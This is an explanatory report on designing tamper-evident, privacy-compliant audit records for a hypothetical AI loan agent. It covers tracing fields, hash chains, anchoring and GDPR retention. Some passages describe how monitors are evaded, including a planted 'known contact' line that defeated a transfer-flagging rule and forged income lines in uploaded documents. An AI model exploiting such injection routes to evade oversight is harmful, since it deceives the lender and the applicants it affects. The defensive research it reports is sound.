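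Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested how easily an investigator could search such records. They planted failures in simulated logs and compared queries on the structured fields with text searches of plain logs, measuring precision, the share of results that are relevant. When they asked which automatic check had evaluated a destructive command, the text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct, for a precision of 0.013, while the structured query had a precision of 1.0. When they asked whether another agent had delegated the action, the text search matched all 13 delegation events, for a precision of 0.077, while the structured query again had a precision of 1.0.

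Text search was a weak baseline, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. A search for the word "guardrail" will match unrelated events that contain it, and a mature tracing product would offer something better. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves, and they attribute part of the improvement to the search software. OpenTelemetry's spans have named attributes too, so querying those might be just as precise for any field they contain. The test gives a good reason to put an approval in its own field instead of in a paragraph of text, but it doesn't establish that these eight fields are better than another structured set.

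The recorder also can't capture an action that bypasses it. If an employee sent the refusal from an ordinary email account, all eight fields would be missing.

### Identifiers that get lost between companies

The lender's trace may cover only its own software. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. Greptime explains that an agent and an MCP server can each produce a trace of the same call with nothing to connect the two. Under OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions, the agent sends its trace identifier with the request. If the server uses that identifier, its spans appear under the agent's in the same trace.

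When another company runs the second agent, which checks the applicant's income at event 7, this works only if both companies cooperate. Suppose the other company's software starts a new trace. The lender can see that it asked for a monthly income and received a number, but the bank statements behind that number are in the new trace, under an identifier the lender doesn't have.

Sampling makes the gap worse. Head sampling is usually based on the trace identifier, so if the two halves of a run have unrelated identifiers, each half is kept or dropped independently. If both companies keep 1% of traces, the chance of keeping both halves is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Of the lender's 10,000 daily runs, about one would have a complete record.

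Vendors are starting to make this easier. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public test of a feature that exports traces from its platform, including those from agents it manages, to the customer's tracing tools. If a vendor has no such feature, the lender can still store the vendor's reference numbers, so that an investigator could at least ask the vendor for the right record. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the identifier of each model response, and a credit bureau's report number would serve the same purpose.

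For disputes between companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a delegation field that holds more than a shared identifier. It contains the requesting agent's identity, the fingerprint of the request in that agent's own log, and the scope of the authority it passed on. They suggest that the requesting company sign this scope. If the second agent pulled two years of bank statements when the lender had authorized three months, the signed scope would help establish which company was at fault.

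### Why the replayed logs had no approvals

Approvals were missing from the replay experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite because almost none of the benchmark runs contained any. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment, report in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that they found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from the largest of their three benchmarks, in 6 of 483 from the second and in 2 of 571 from the third.

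In the largest benchmark, the user sends only one message per run, at the start, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent must get a customer's confirmation before changing an order or a booking. In 52.5% of those runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the change. An agent's log can therefore contain approvals if the task gives someone a chance to approve.

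But those permissions were all in the text of the conversation. A search of the tools' names found no approval tool at all. With content capture off, every one of these approvals would disappear from the record. If the lender's officers approve refusals by typing "fine, go ahead" in a chat window, its bare spans will have the same gap. (The timestamps that the replayed logs also lacked are less of a worry, because every span has them.)

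Recording more fields reduced the false alarms but also the share of attacks caught. On the benchmark's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. A rule that used the recipient's identity to flag only transfers to unfamiliar recipients caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. However, planting a single line that named the attacker as a known contact evaded this second rule in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers closed this gap, for the attacks they tested, by trusting a recipient only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made.

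The lender faces a similar risk if an applicant uploads a bank statement with an added line that reads like an official income check. To expose this, the record should link the income figure to the call that returned it and identify the file as the applicant's upload. If the harness copied the source label from the document's text, the label would be useless because the applicant can alter that text.

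Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before, the state after, and whether the content came from a trusted system. They say the harness has all of these when it calls a tool. They add that an approval field stays empty if the process never gives anyone a chance to approve.

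### A field list for the loan agent

The list below combines these proposals with the questions that the lender's five readers ask. "Default" means that ordinary spans contain the field. "Opt-in" means that OpenTelemetry has a place for it but does not record it unless enabled. "Add" means that the lender must define at least part of it.

**Invented example: what the loan agent should record, and who needs it**

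| Field | Source | Engineer | Investigator | Regulator | Court | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and durations | Default | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Order and time of each step | Default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Identifiers for the run, handoffs and vendors' records | Default, add vendors' numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Versions of the model, harness and instructions | Partly default, add the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
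| Outcome of the application | Add | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lending policy's version and fingerprint | Add | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool arguments and results, linked to their sources | Opt-in, add the links | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Proposed refusal and its grounds | Opt-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval request, decision and time | Add | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
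| Officer's identity and authority | Add | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the harness displayed to the officer | Add | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Letter as sent, and whether it went out | Opt-in | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The engineer has some use for eleven of the twelve fields, so the lender would gain little from a second capture system. The engineer has no use for the twelfth, the officer's identity and authority, so someone outside the engineering team has to ask for it before the agent goes into service.

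## Storing the record: one store or two, and proof against alteration

On the day the agent refuses the applicant, one record with those twelve fields could serve everyone. After that, the engineer wants to search it quickly, correct mistakes in it and delete it once the fault is gone, while the applicant wants the lender to keep it unchanged until someone has dealt with her complaint. So the lender has to decide how many copies to keep, who can change them, and how an outsider could detect a change.

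### How much data there is

The hypothetical lender's agent writes 12 events per application, or 120,000 a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event for their structured records, including the data used to detect tampering. The table uses an assumed 20 kB per event for the text of prompts, documents and answers.

**Invented example: storage for the loan agent**

| What the lender keeps | One day | Six months | Ten years |
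|---|---|---|---|
| Records without the text | 61 MB | 11 GB | 224 GB |
| Text | 2.4 GB | 440 GB | 8.8 TB |

Ten years of records without text take about half as much space as six months of text, so storage cost is a poor reason to delete the records without text after 14 days.

The estimate of 240 kB of text per run, or roughly 60,000 tokens, may be too low, because some agent runs involve several times that. But much of the text repeats. All 10,000 runs in a day read the same lending policy, so the lender could store the policy once and put only its fingerprint in each record.

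### One store, two stores or two recorders

The cheapest option is to send everything to the engineers' tracing store. *Externalization in LLM Agents* comes closest to arguing for this, assigning the same execution records to debugging and auditing. Some products work roughly this way. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the company's agent software has no audit database of its own and writes security events, such as decisions about who may use a tool, to its ordinary log output. Customers send that output to a log service, where they decide how long to keep it and whether anyone can alter it.

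In a shared store, the same retention and editing permissions often apply to every record. If a manager cuts retention from 400 days to 14 to save money, the evidence of who approved the refusal is deleted along with the timings. Anyone who can correct a trace can also falsify event 11.

Alternatively, the harness can capture each event once and copy the fields outsiders need into an accountability store that engineers can't edit. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a component that builds a separate audit record of each agent session from OpenTelemetry data. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that requires any raw debugging data to go into a separate system, linked to the audit record by an identifier. Both are Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many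 of the internet's technical standards.

Shah and Kathrotia's experiment supports capturing events once. They also want to keep approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent can't modify, because an agent can change its own files and memory, and restoring an earlier state deletes part of the run's history.

The main weakness of this design is that anything the capture misses is missing from both stores. The copying also has to happen before any sampling and before any software trims or rewrites fields, or the accountability store will have the same losses.

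Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose several independent recorders in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They argue that an agent's record of itself can be useful telemetry, but can't on its own give a third party evidence that is impossible to disown later. In their design, the user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own part, and a shared identifier links the records. For the refused loan, the credit bureau would record the queries it received and the mail service would record the letter. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the platform that operates the log signs the entries so that an agent can't forge its own.

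Independent recorders cost more and require outside services to cooperate. A recorder outside the harness also captures less, because it can log a tool call that passes through it but not a summary that dropped one of the lender's instructions. Two records can also disagree, which is awkward for the lender but might help the applicant. If the lender's record omits the retry at event 5 and the bureau's contains two queries, the applicant can find out why her credit record shows two inquiries.

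| | Shared store | One capture, two stores | Independent recorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | A second copy of selected fields | More software to run, and agreements with outside services |
| How it fails | Short retention, sampling or an edit removes evidence | A gap in the capture appears in both stores | Records disagree, or a service refuses to record |
| Who can write | The harness and the engineers | Only the harness writes to the accountability store | Each recorder writes to its own store |
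| Who can delete | Whoever runs the tracing store | For the accountability store, someone outside engineering | Whoever runs each store |
| Who argues for it | *Externalization in LLM Agents*, by implication | Sato, Sharif, Shah and Kathrotia | Kühlewind and Birkholz, IETF |

Capturing the trace once and keeping it in two stores seems the best choice for the lender. This costs little more than a shared store, and in a dispute the lender or the applicant can still ask the credit bureau for its own records.

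### Getting every event into the store

Standard tracing software can lose events on the way to either store. AI.Sentinel is a tool that can send its audit entries through OpenTelemetry. Its documentation, *OpenTelemetry forwarder*, explains that the default queue holds 2,048 records. If the receiving program is down and the queue fills up, OpenTelemetry drops new records. AI.Sentinel's counter of dropped entries doesn't include these, because the loss happens inside OpenTelemetry's code.

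The lender's agent writes about 1.4 events a second on average, so the queue would hold roughly 25 minutes of them. If an outage lasted longer, an engineer could do without the missing timings, but an applicant refused during it would have no record of the approval.

ApeiroRA's *Audit Logging* says that audit logs differ from ordinary logs because companies usually have to keep them for a long time and software providers must guarantee that every entry arrives. The project aims to add this guarantee to OpenTelemetry. In a GitHub proposal, mlenkeit (2024), representing the software company SAP, asked for an OpenTelemetry working group on audit logging.

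One obstacle was OpenTelemetry's rule that its programming interface never raises an error in the program that uses it. The rule makes sense for monitoring, because a monitoring fault shouldn't crash an online shop. But a program about to send a refusal letter should get an error if it fails to record the approval for it.

OpenTelemetry's governance committee turned down the proposal on 30 October 2025. It agreed that audit logging was within the project's scope but wanted to finish existing work first. It advised the group to continue on its own. A committee member later suggested working with the developers of the Collector, OpenTelemetry's program for receiving and forwarding data.

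Developers at SAP have written two audit logging prototypes, neither of which is part of OpenTelemetry. Falkenberg (2026), in *Add initial audit logging pipeline (API, SDK, OTLP exporter, and autoconfigure)*, adds a separate audit interface for Java, with receipts for delivered records. MJarmo (2025), in *POC for go auditlog sdk*, does similar work for Go.

A June 2026 review of the Go version showed how easily such software can lose records. By default, the program did not wait for the store to confirm that it had received a record. When retries ran out, it dropped records without returning an error to the program that had sent them, and it kept no count of the losses. MJarmo then made waiting the default and added the errors and the count, but the code still has a "do not merge" label.

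For now, the lender would have to build this part itself. The harness could save each audit event to disk, resend it until the store confirms receipt, and give it a unique identifier so that the store can discard duplicates. It also needs a rule for whether the agent should stop or act without a record during a long outage. A refusal letter can wait an hour, but blocking a fraudulent payment can't, so the operator of an agent that does this might accept a delayed record.

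### How a hash chain exposes a change

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, a hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to construct two different records with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each record contains the fingerprint of the record before it. For record *N*, the draft's formula is

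prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(JCS(record(*N* − 1))).

JCS is a standard way of writing out structured data, with the fields in a fixed order. Without such a rule, two programs could write the same record with its fields in different orders and get different fingerprints, which would look like tampering. Sharif's draft therefore requires every program to use JCS.

The table shows the last three events of the loan run as a separate chain. The fingerprints are made up and shortened to four characters. The auditor calculates the last column from the stored record.

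**Invented example: a chain of three events**

| Event | Content | Stored fingerprint of the previous record | Calculated fingerprint of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Approval requested at 30.2 seconds | None | 7c1e |
| 11 | Officer 17 approved at 71.2 seconds | 7c1e | b04d |
| 12 | Refusal letter sent at 72.9 seconds | b04d | 95fa |

Suppose an employee later changes "Officer 17" to "Officer 23". An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint of event 11 now gets e832. Event 12 still contains b04d, so the chain is broken between the two events.

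If the employee changes event 12 instead, the chain reveals nothing, because no later record contains its fingerprint.

The employee could also hide the change to event 11 by writing e832 into event 12 and updating every later record in the same way. Rebuilding six months of the lender's chain would take about 18 minutes at about 48 microseconds per event, the speed that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for recording. A hash chain therefore exposes careless edits and edits by people who can reach only part of the log, but on its own it doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log.

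Sharif's draft starts a new chain for each agent session, and the first record in each chain doesn't link to anything earlier. If the lender treats every application as a session, it could delete the applicant's entire run without breaking any other chain. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, keeping a fingerprint of each finished session in a separate store that only accepts additions, which would expose the deletion.

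### Merkle trees and signatures

A recorder can protect the last entry by sealing records in batches with a *Merkle tree*. For four records, A to D, it works like this:

1. The recorder calculates the fingerprint of each record.
2. It joins the fingerprints of A and B and calculates the fingerprint of the pair, then does the same for C and D.
3. It joins the two results and calculates one last fingerprint, called the *root*.

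A change to any record changes the root. To prove that C belongs to the batch, the lender needs to supply only C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. An auditor can calculate the root from these and compare it with the one the recorder saved. In a batch of 100 records, the lender can prove that the officer's approval is included by supplying the approval and seven fingerprints, without showing the auditor the other 99 records.

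Bindschaedler and colleagues also link the batches to one another. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values, the linked fingerprint is

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one will refer to a fingerprint that no surviving batch has.

Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote a record. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An employee who can edit the database but lacks the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a changed record, but the lender can if it holds the key.

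It therefore matters who signs. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the approval field contain a signature or token tying the approver to the specific action. If the loan officer's own key signed this refusal, an engineer couldn't add the officer's approval afterwards.

Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a log on four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and signatures. The scale is useful for comparing technical features, but it leaves out who runs the store and who holds the keys. An operator who holds the only key to a signed log may be able to falsify it more easily than an unsigned log that someone else stores.

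### Anchoring the log outside the company

*Anchoring* means storing a fingerprint of the log where the log's operator can't change it. If the lender sends the regulator the latest fingerprint every evening and then rebuilds the chain a month later, the new fingerprints won't match the ones the regulator holds.

Anchoring also exposes a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two versions of the same log. The lender could show the court a log in which officer 17 approved the refusal, and show the regulator one in which officer 23 did. Both versions would pass every internal check, but only one could match the anchored fingerprint. This works only if the court and the regulator know which anchors are the lender's official ones. Otherwise, the lender could anchor each version under a different identity.

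The fingerprint can go to a *timestamping authority*, which signs it together with the time, or to a *transparency log*, which adds it to a list that only accepts additions and issues a receipt. Both options require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. A public blockchain doesn't require this agreement, so Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their logs on one.

They measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices. With one anchor per 100 events, 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum. The lender's 120,000 events a day would cost about $8,260 on the main blockchain or $2.75 on layer 2.

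Less frequent anchors are cheaper but leave recent entries exposed for longer. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave a gap of 100 seconds, and batches of 1,000 leave about 17 minutes. For the lender, one anchor a day might be enough, at a cost of about $7 even on the main blockchain. Complaints usually arrive days or weeks after a refusal, and by then the fingerprint would be out of the lender's hands. But a daily anchor wouldn't stop an officer who noticed a mistake and had the record changed before the next anchor.

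A blockchain is probably unnecessary here, because a regulator could choose one timestamping authority for all lenders. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. They argue for a blockchain mainly for disputes between companies that have no such agreement, and they haven't tested it against the alternatives.

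### What the tampering tests found

To test these layers, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Structured log only | With a hash chain | With Merkle batches added | With anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
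| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of tampering that the software detected, and it raised no false alarms. The hash chain missed an edit or deletion only at the last entry. It scored 90% because the test used ten positions, so the score doesn't mean that every edit has a one-in-ten chance of being missed. Merkle batches also detected changes to the last entry, and only anchoring detected the forks.

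The result for Merkle batches depends on two favorable conditions. First, the log of 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the recorder had already sealed the last entry. In a running system, up to 99 recent entries would still be unsealed. Second, the check relied on fingerprints that the recorder had saved when it sealed the batch. Someone who could rewrite those as well would go undetected until the lender compared the root with an outside copy.

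This protection adds very little delay. The complete system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with about 20 for plain logging. At that rate, the twelve events of the loan run would take about 0.6 milliseconds of the 73-second run. One event in a hundred took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the software then prepared an anchor. A production system could submit the anchor in the background.

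A recorder that can also stop an action takes longer. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call against the company's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. They report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, with a delay of no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. These figures include the rule check and a network round trip, so they don't show that signing is far slower than hashing.

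Even 23 milliseconds is negligible next to a model call that lasts seconds. False alarms would be a bigger problem. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set, but it also stopped or flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the loan agent makes five tool calls per application, Aegis would stop or flag about 600 harmless calls a day at that rate.

### What an unaltered record can leave out

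*Integrity* means that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them. *Completeness* means that every relevant action has an entry. All the methods above concern integrity. A log can pass every integrity test and still be badly incomplete.

If the agent acts through a route that the recorder doesn't cover, there is no entry to protect. An operator can also suppress an event before it reaches the recorder. The recorder then gives the next event the next sequence number, so the chain has no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system can't detect this kind of omission from the log alone.

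Entries written after a break-in are unreliable too, because an attacker who controls the machine can write false entries with correct fingerprints and valid signatures. Anchors protect what the recorder wrote before the attack, so frequent anchoring limits how much of the log is in doubt.

The operator can also write false entries itself. If the lender's harness shows the officer a two-line summary but records that it displayed the whole file, the false entry will still have an intact chain, a valid signature and an anchor. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the store. That is reasonable in work aimed mostly at attacks on the agent, but it means their results can't reassure an applicant who distrusts the lender.

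Outside records are the best check on completeness. If the credit bureau received 10,300 queries from the lender on one day and the lender's log contains 10,290, ten are missing from the log. The lender could check the number of refusal letters against the log in the same way. These checks need only totals and reference numbers, so they are much cheaper than a second full recorder.

Special hardware might also help. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the exact version that is running. An auditor could use that statement to check that the agent's tool calls went through an unmodified recorder. This would make the recorder harder, though not impossible, to bypass. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this approach to future work.

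### Giving the record to a third party

A third party that holds only the fingerprints of the records can help expose an alteration, but if the lender deletes the records, the fingerprints prove only that something existed. A third party with a full copy can also replace records the lender lost or destroyed. Six months of the lender's records take up just 11 GB without the text, so storage cost is no obstacle to keeping a full copy.

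Kühlewind and Birkholz want an auditing service, separate from the agent it records, to sign the records and register them with a transparency log before they leave the company's systems. If an auditor needs protection against a dishonest log operator, the service can register the records with several logs and check that they agree. They also describe an arrangement that needs fewer resources, in which each agent sends its records to the store of the agent it deals with. The lender's agent and the income-checking agent would then each leave a copy with the other's operator.

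Using an outside custodian still requires trust. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design can't handle collusion among all the operators, or a service that refuses to record what happened. A custodian that the lender pays and can dismiss may also be slow to report a missing batch. The contract should let the custodian report gaps directly to the regulator, and should let the lender order a deletion only if it gives a reason, which the custodian records.

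Storing a full copy with another company also exposes the applicant's data to more people. Registering only a fingerprint reveals much less, but Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that it still discloses that an interaction took place and when.

### The draft format for agent audit trails

Sharif turns many of these ideas into a specific format. Each record has twelve required fields, including the agent's version, the type of action, the outcome and the fingerprint of the previous record. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional.

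The IETF has not adopted the format as a standard. When Sharif posted the first version in March 2026, the IETF's tracker listed it as an individual draft with no responsible area director. The second version, from 19 August, still has the author's name in its draft name, where a draft adopted by an IETF working group would normally have "ietf". It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The second version also gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them.

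The most useful addition in the second version is a rule that, in a system that counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the recorder must write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. The draft expects another entry afterwards. For event 12, the first entry would record that the harness had authorized the letter, and the second that the letter had gone out. If the second is missing, an investigator knows that something failed or that someone suppressed the result. A log written only afterwards can't prove that anybody checked the letter before the agent sent it.

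But the recorder supplies the time on each entry, so it could be made to write both entries afterwards and backdate them. An outside timestamp would rule this out if the harness obtained it before sending the letter and the mail service independently recorded when the letter was sent.

Two of the draft's privacy rules would cause problems for the refused applicant. One recommends recording a pseudonym or role instead of the name of anyone who intervenes. The lender would then need a separate list matching pseudonyms to officers, and would have to keep it for as long as it keeps the records.

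The draft also allows only fingerprints of raw inputs and outputs in the audit record, and puts raw data "for debugging" in the other system. But the model's grounds for refusing the loan are raw output, and the applicant needs them more than the engineer does. If the lender cleared its debugging store after 14 days, it could still prove that the model had given grounds for the refusal, but nobody could read them. The lender should keep the text of event 9 for as long as the accountability record that refers to it, even if it deletes the rest of the debugging data much sooner.

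## Limiting what the record reveals about people

Keeping the text of event 9 would let the applicant find out why the lender refused her. But the text also contains her income, her debts and possibly the names of people who pay her, and the lender would store it for years. In the EU, data protection law limits what the lender may keep, for how long and for what purpose.

### Whose information is in a trace

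**Invented example: whose information the loan trace contains**

| Whose information | Where it appears | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Events 2, 5, 7 and 9 | Her address, income and debts, and the refusal itself |
| Other people | The bank statements at event 7 | Her employer, her landlord, a former husband who pays maintenance |
| The loan officer | Events 10 and 11 | The officer's name, decision and working speed |
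| The lender | Event 8 and the instructions in every model call | The lending policy, and perhaps passwords for outside services |

The people named in the bank statements never applied for a loan and probably don't know the lender holds data about them. Some of that data could be sensitive. A payment to a clinic may point to an illness, and a monthly fee to a trade union reveals membership. *Tech futures*, a report on agents from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists the unintended use or inference of such data among the risks of agents. The January 2026 report isn't formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out.

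AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, calls activity logs a "shadow memory". Logs can protect people by letting an auditor check what an agent did, but they do harm when a company uses them for "hyper-surveillance", leaks them or trains models on them. AEPD is particularly concerned about components that several services share. If the lender uses one model for loans, fraud checks and customer service, anyone who can read that model's log can combine prompts from all three to build a profile of a customer.

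Stored traces sometimes leak. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's services. One column was named "span_name", so this was apparently tracing data of the kind engineers use for debugging. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

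The longer a company keeps its logs, the more people a leak affects, which is a much better reason to delete them than saving money on storage. At 10,000 applications a day, a leak of the lender's text would expose 140,000 applications if the lender deletes text after 14 days, about 1.8 million if after six months, and about 11 million if after three years.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Under *purpose limitation*, a company must specify why it collects data and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. The ICO warns that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly because its tasks are open-ended. "Operating the loan agent" would be too broad, since it could justify almost any use of the data. "Finding faults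 in the agent" and "answering complaints about refusals" are narrower, and the lender can tell applicants about both in advance.

*Data minimisation* means collecting only what the purpose requires. Fixing the agent rarely requires anyone's bank statements, but answering a complaint about the income figure may, so a lender that does both can justify keeping more. *Storage limitation* means not keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no retention periods, so the lender has to choose its own and justify them.

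Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR also lets the applicant ask for a copy of the personal data the lender holds about her, including her data in the trace. She may not get the officer's name this way, though. In a 2023 case brought by a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but normally not which employees did so on the bank's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their GDPR rights. Even then, the bank must take the employees' rights into account. If the lender wants to give every refused applicant the officer's name, it needs a separate justification and should warn its officers.

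She can also ask the lender to erase her data, but the lender can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation, such as the AI Act's six-month minimum, or to defend itself against a claim. A less familiar right may help her more, because it lets her require the lender to keep data it no longer needs if she needs that data for a legal claim. This partly fills a gap in the AI Act, which doesn't oblige a company to stop deleting logs when somebody complains. But she has to know that the trace exists and ask before the lender deletes it.

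AEPD says that companies must design an agent's memory so that people can exercise these rights. For the lender, that means putting an application number on every record. Without any identifiers, the lender couldn't find the applicant's trace among 1.8 million others, even though leaving them out might look better for privacy.

### Can the lender use debugging data to judge people?

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a case in which a company copied customer data for debugging. In 2018, after a server fault, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, then failed to delete the copy. The next year, an ethical hacker accessed data on about 322,000 people and told the company. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (2022) for guidance because it thought purpose limitation did not make clear whether a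 company may copy lawfully collected data into a test database.

The Court answered that a company may do so if the new use is compatible with the original purpose. It saw a link between the two purposes in Digi's case, because errors in a customer database can disrupt the service customers have signed up for. But the company may not keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs require.

By this reasoning, the lender can use the applicant's trace to repair the agent. Repairs are much harder to connect with a decision on her next loan or with the officer's annual review.

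CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), the French data protection regulator's recommendation on logging, warns that logs can reveal how employees behave at work, and that using them for anything other than security may divert them from their intended purpose. It suggests that people with access to the logs agree to written rules on acceptable use. The recommendation isn't binding, and it concerns logs of who opened or changed personal data, so it applies to agent traces only by analogy.

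CNIL accepts the use of logs for internal control if the company can show a risk of staff misusing people's data and has documented procedures for investigating it. AEPD also says that traceability can serve to control employees who use an agent, to prevent abuse and bias. Checking whether an officer approves refusals without opening the files could qualify if the lender had announced this purpose and told its officers what it records, but ranking officers by speed probably wouldn't.

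### How long, and in how much detail

CNIL recommends keeping logs for between six months and a year. It considers this long enough to detect intrusions in most cases and short enough to limit the data that someone could steal or misuse. For internal control, it says that a maximum of three years can be justified in the most common cases. A company may keep logs longer if a law requires it or if the logs serve a specific purpose, such as managing litigation or being transparent with the people concerned, but it should document its reasons. According to Mondaq, CNIL applied the same six-month to one-year range in a 2026 recommendation on web filtering.

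CNIL recommends that each entry identify the individual who acted, the time, the operation and the data concerned, referring to the data without copying it. Naming the officer is more useful to the applicant than using the pseudonym that Sharif's draft format recommends. The advice against copying is hard to reconcile with content capture, which copies everything the model reads.

AEPD wants companies to log more, including the information an agent uses in its reasoning, the sources it consults and the outside services it calls. It also suggests keeping intermediate data and the settings that control randomness, so that a decision can be repeated. But it advises a "no log" policy for shared components, under which the model's log would contain only the origin and type of each request, and the text would go into a separate log for each use. The lender could largely satisfy both regulators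 by storing each text once, in a store used only for loan decisions, and putting references to it everywhere else.

These rules may change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which information that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily be personal. Under that definition, an outside custodian might be able to treat the lender's traces as anonymous once the lender had replaced the names with codes. The member states' negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), instead keeps the current definition and clarifies what counts as replacing names with codes.

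The member states also want to simplify how companies respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A lender might try to use such a rule against an applicant who asks for her whole trace. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. That could affect the loan officer. The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by late October, so the current GDPR still applies.

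### Redaction, pseudonyms and keyed hashes

The simplest technical protection is *redaction*, which removes names, account numbers and similar details before the harness stores a record. Software can recognize an account number by its format, but it may miss a phrase like "my ex-husband at the bakery". If it catches 99% of identifying details and a run contains 200, an average of two remain in the trace, and the chance that none remain is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

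Redaction can also remove too much. Without the income figure, nobody can check whether the refusal followed the lending policy, and the lender can't restore the figure later. Shah and Kathrotia propose labeling each piece of text by how confidential it is. The harness could then protect everything that came from the bank statements without detecting each name. This works only if every summary the agent makes keeps the label.

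A *pseudonym* replaces the applicant's name with a code such as "applicant 4821", and the lender stores the list matching codes to names separately. An engineer can still follow one applicant through the whole run. But the data remains personal for anyone who can get the list, and sometimes for people who can't, because a job title, postcode and salary together may identify someone. CNIL recommends pseudonyms when a company deletes its main data in less than six months, so that the logs don't keep what the company has promised to delete.

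The lender could also calculate the code from the applicant's details with a hash function. This is weak protection on its own, because an attacker can hash every plausible value and look for a match. If monthly incomes are whole numbers of euros up to 20,000, a computer can try them all in well under a second. A *keyed hash* adds a secret key to the calculation, so only someone with the key can test guesses. If the lender changes the key, however, it can no longer match new codes with old ones. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for text that somebody will have to read.

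### Keeping the text outside the chain

Erasing text from a hash chain breaks the chain, so an auditor can't distinguish a lawful erasure from a cover-up. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by putting only a short record of each event in the chain, with identifiers, the fingerprint of the full content, and a few readable details such as the tool's name and the time. The content itself goes into a separate store, which the recorder can encrypt. The lender can later delete the content without breaking the chain.

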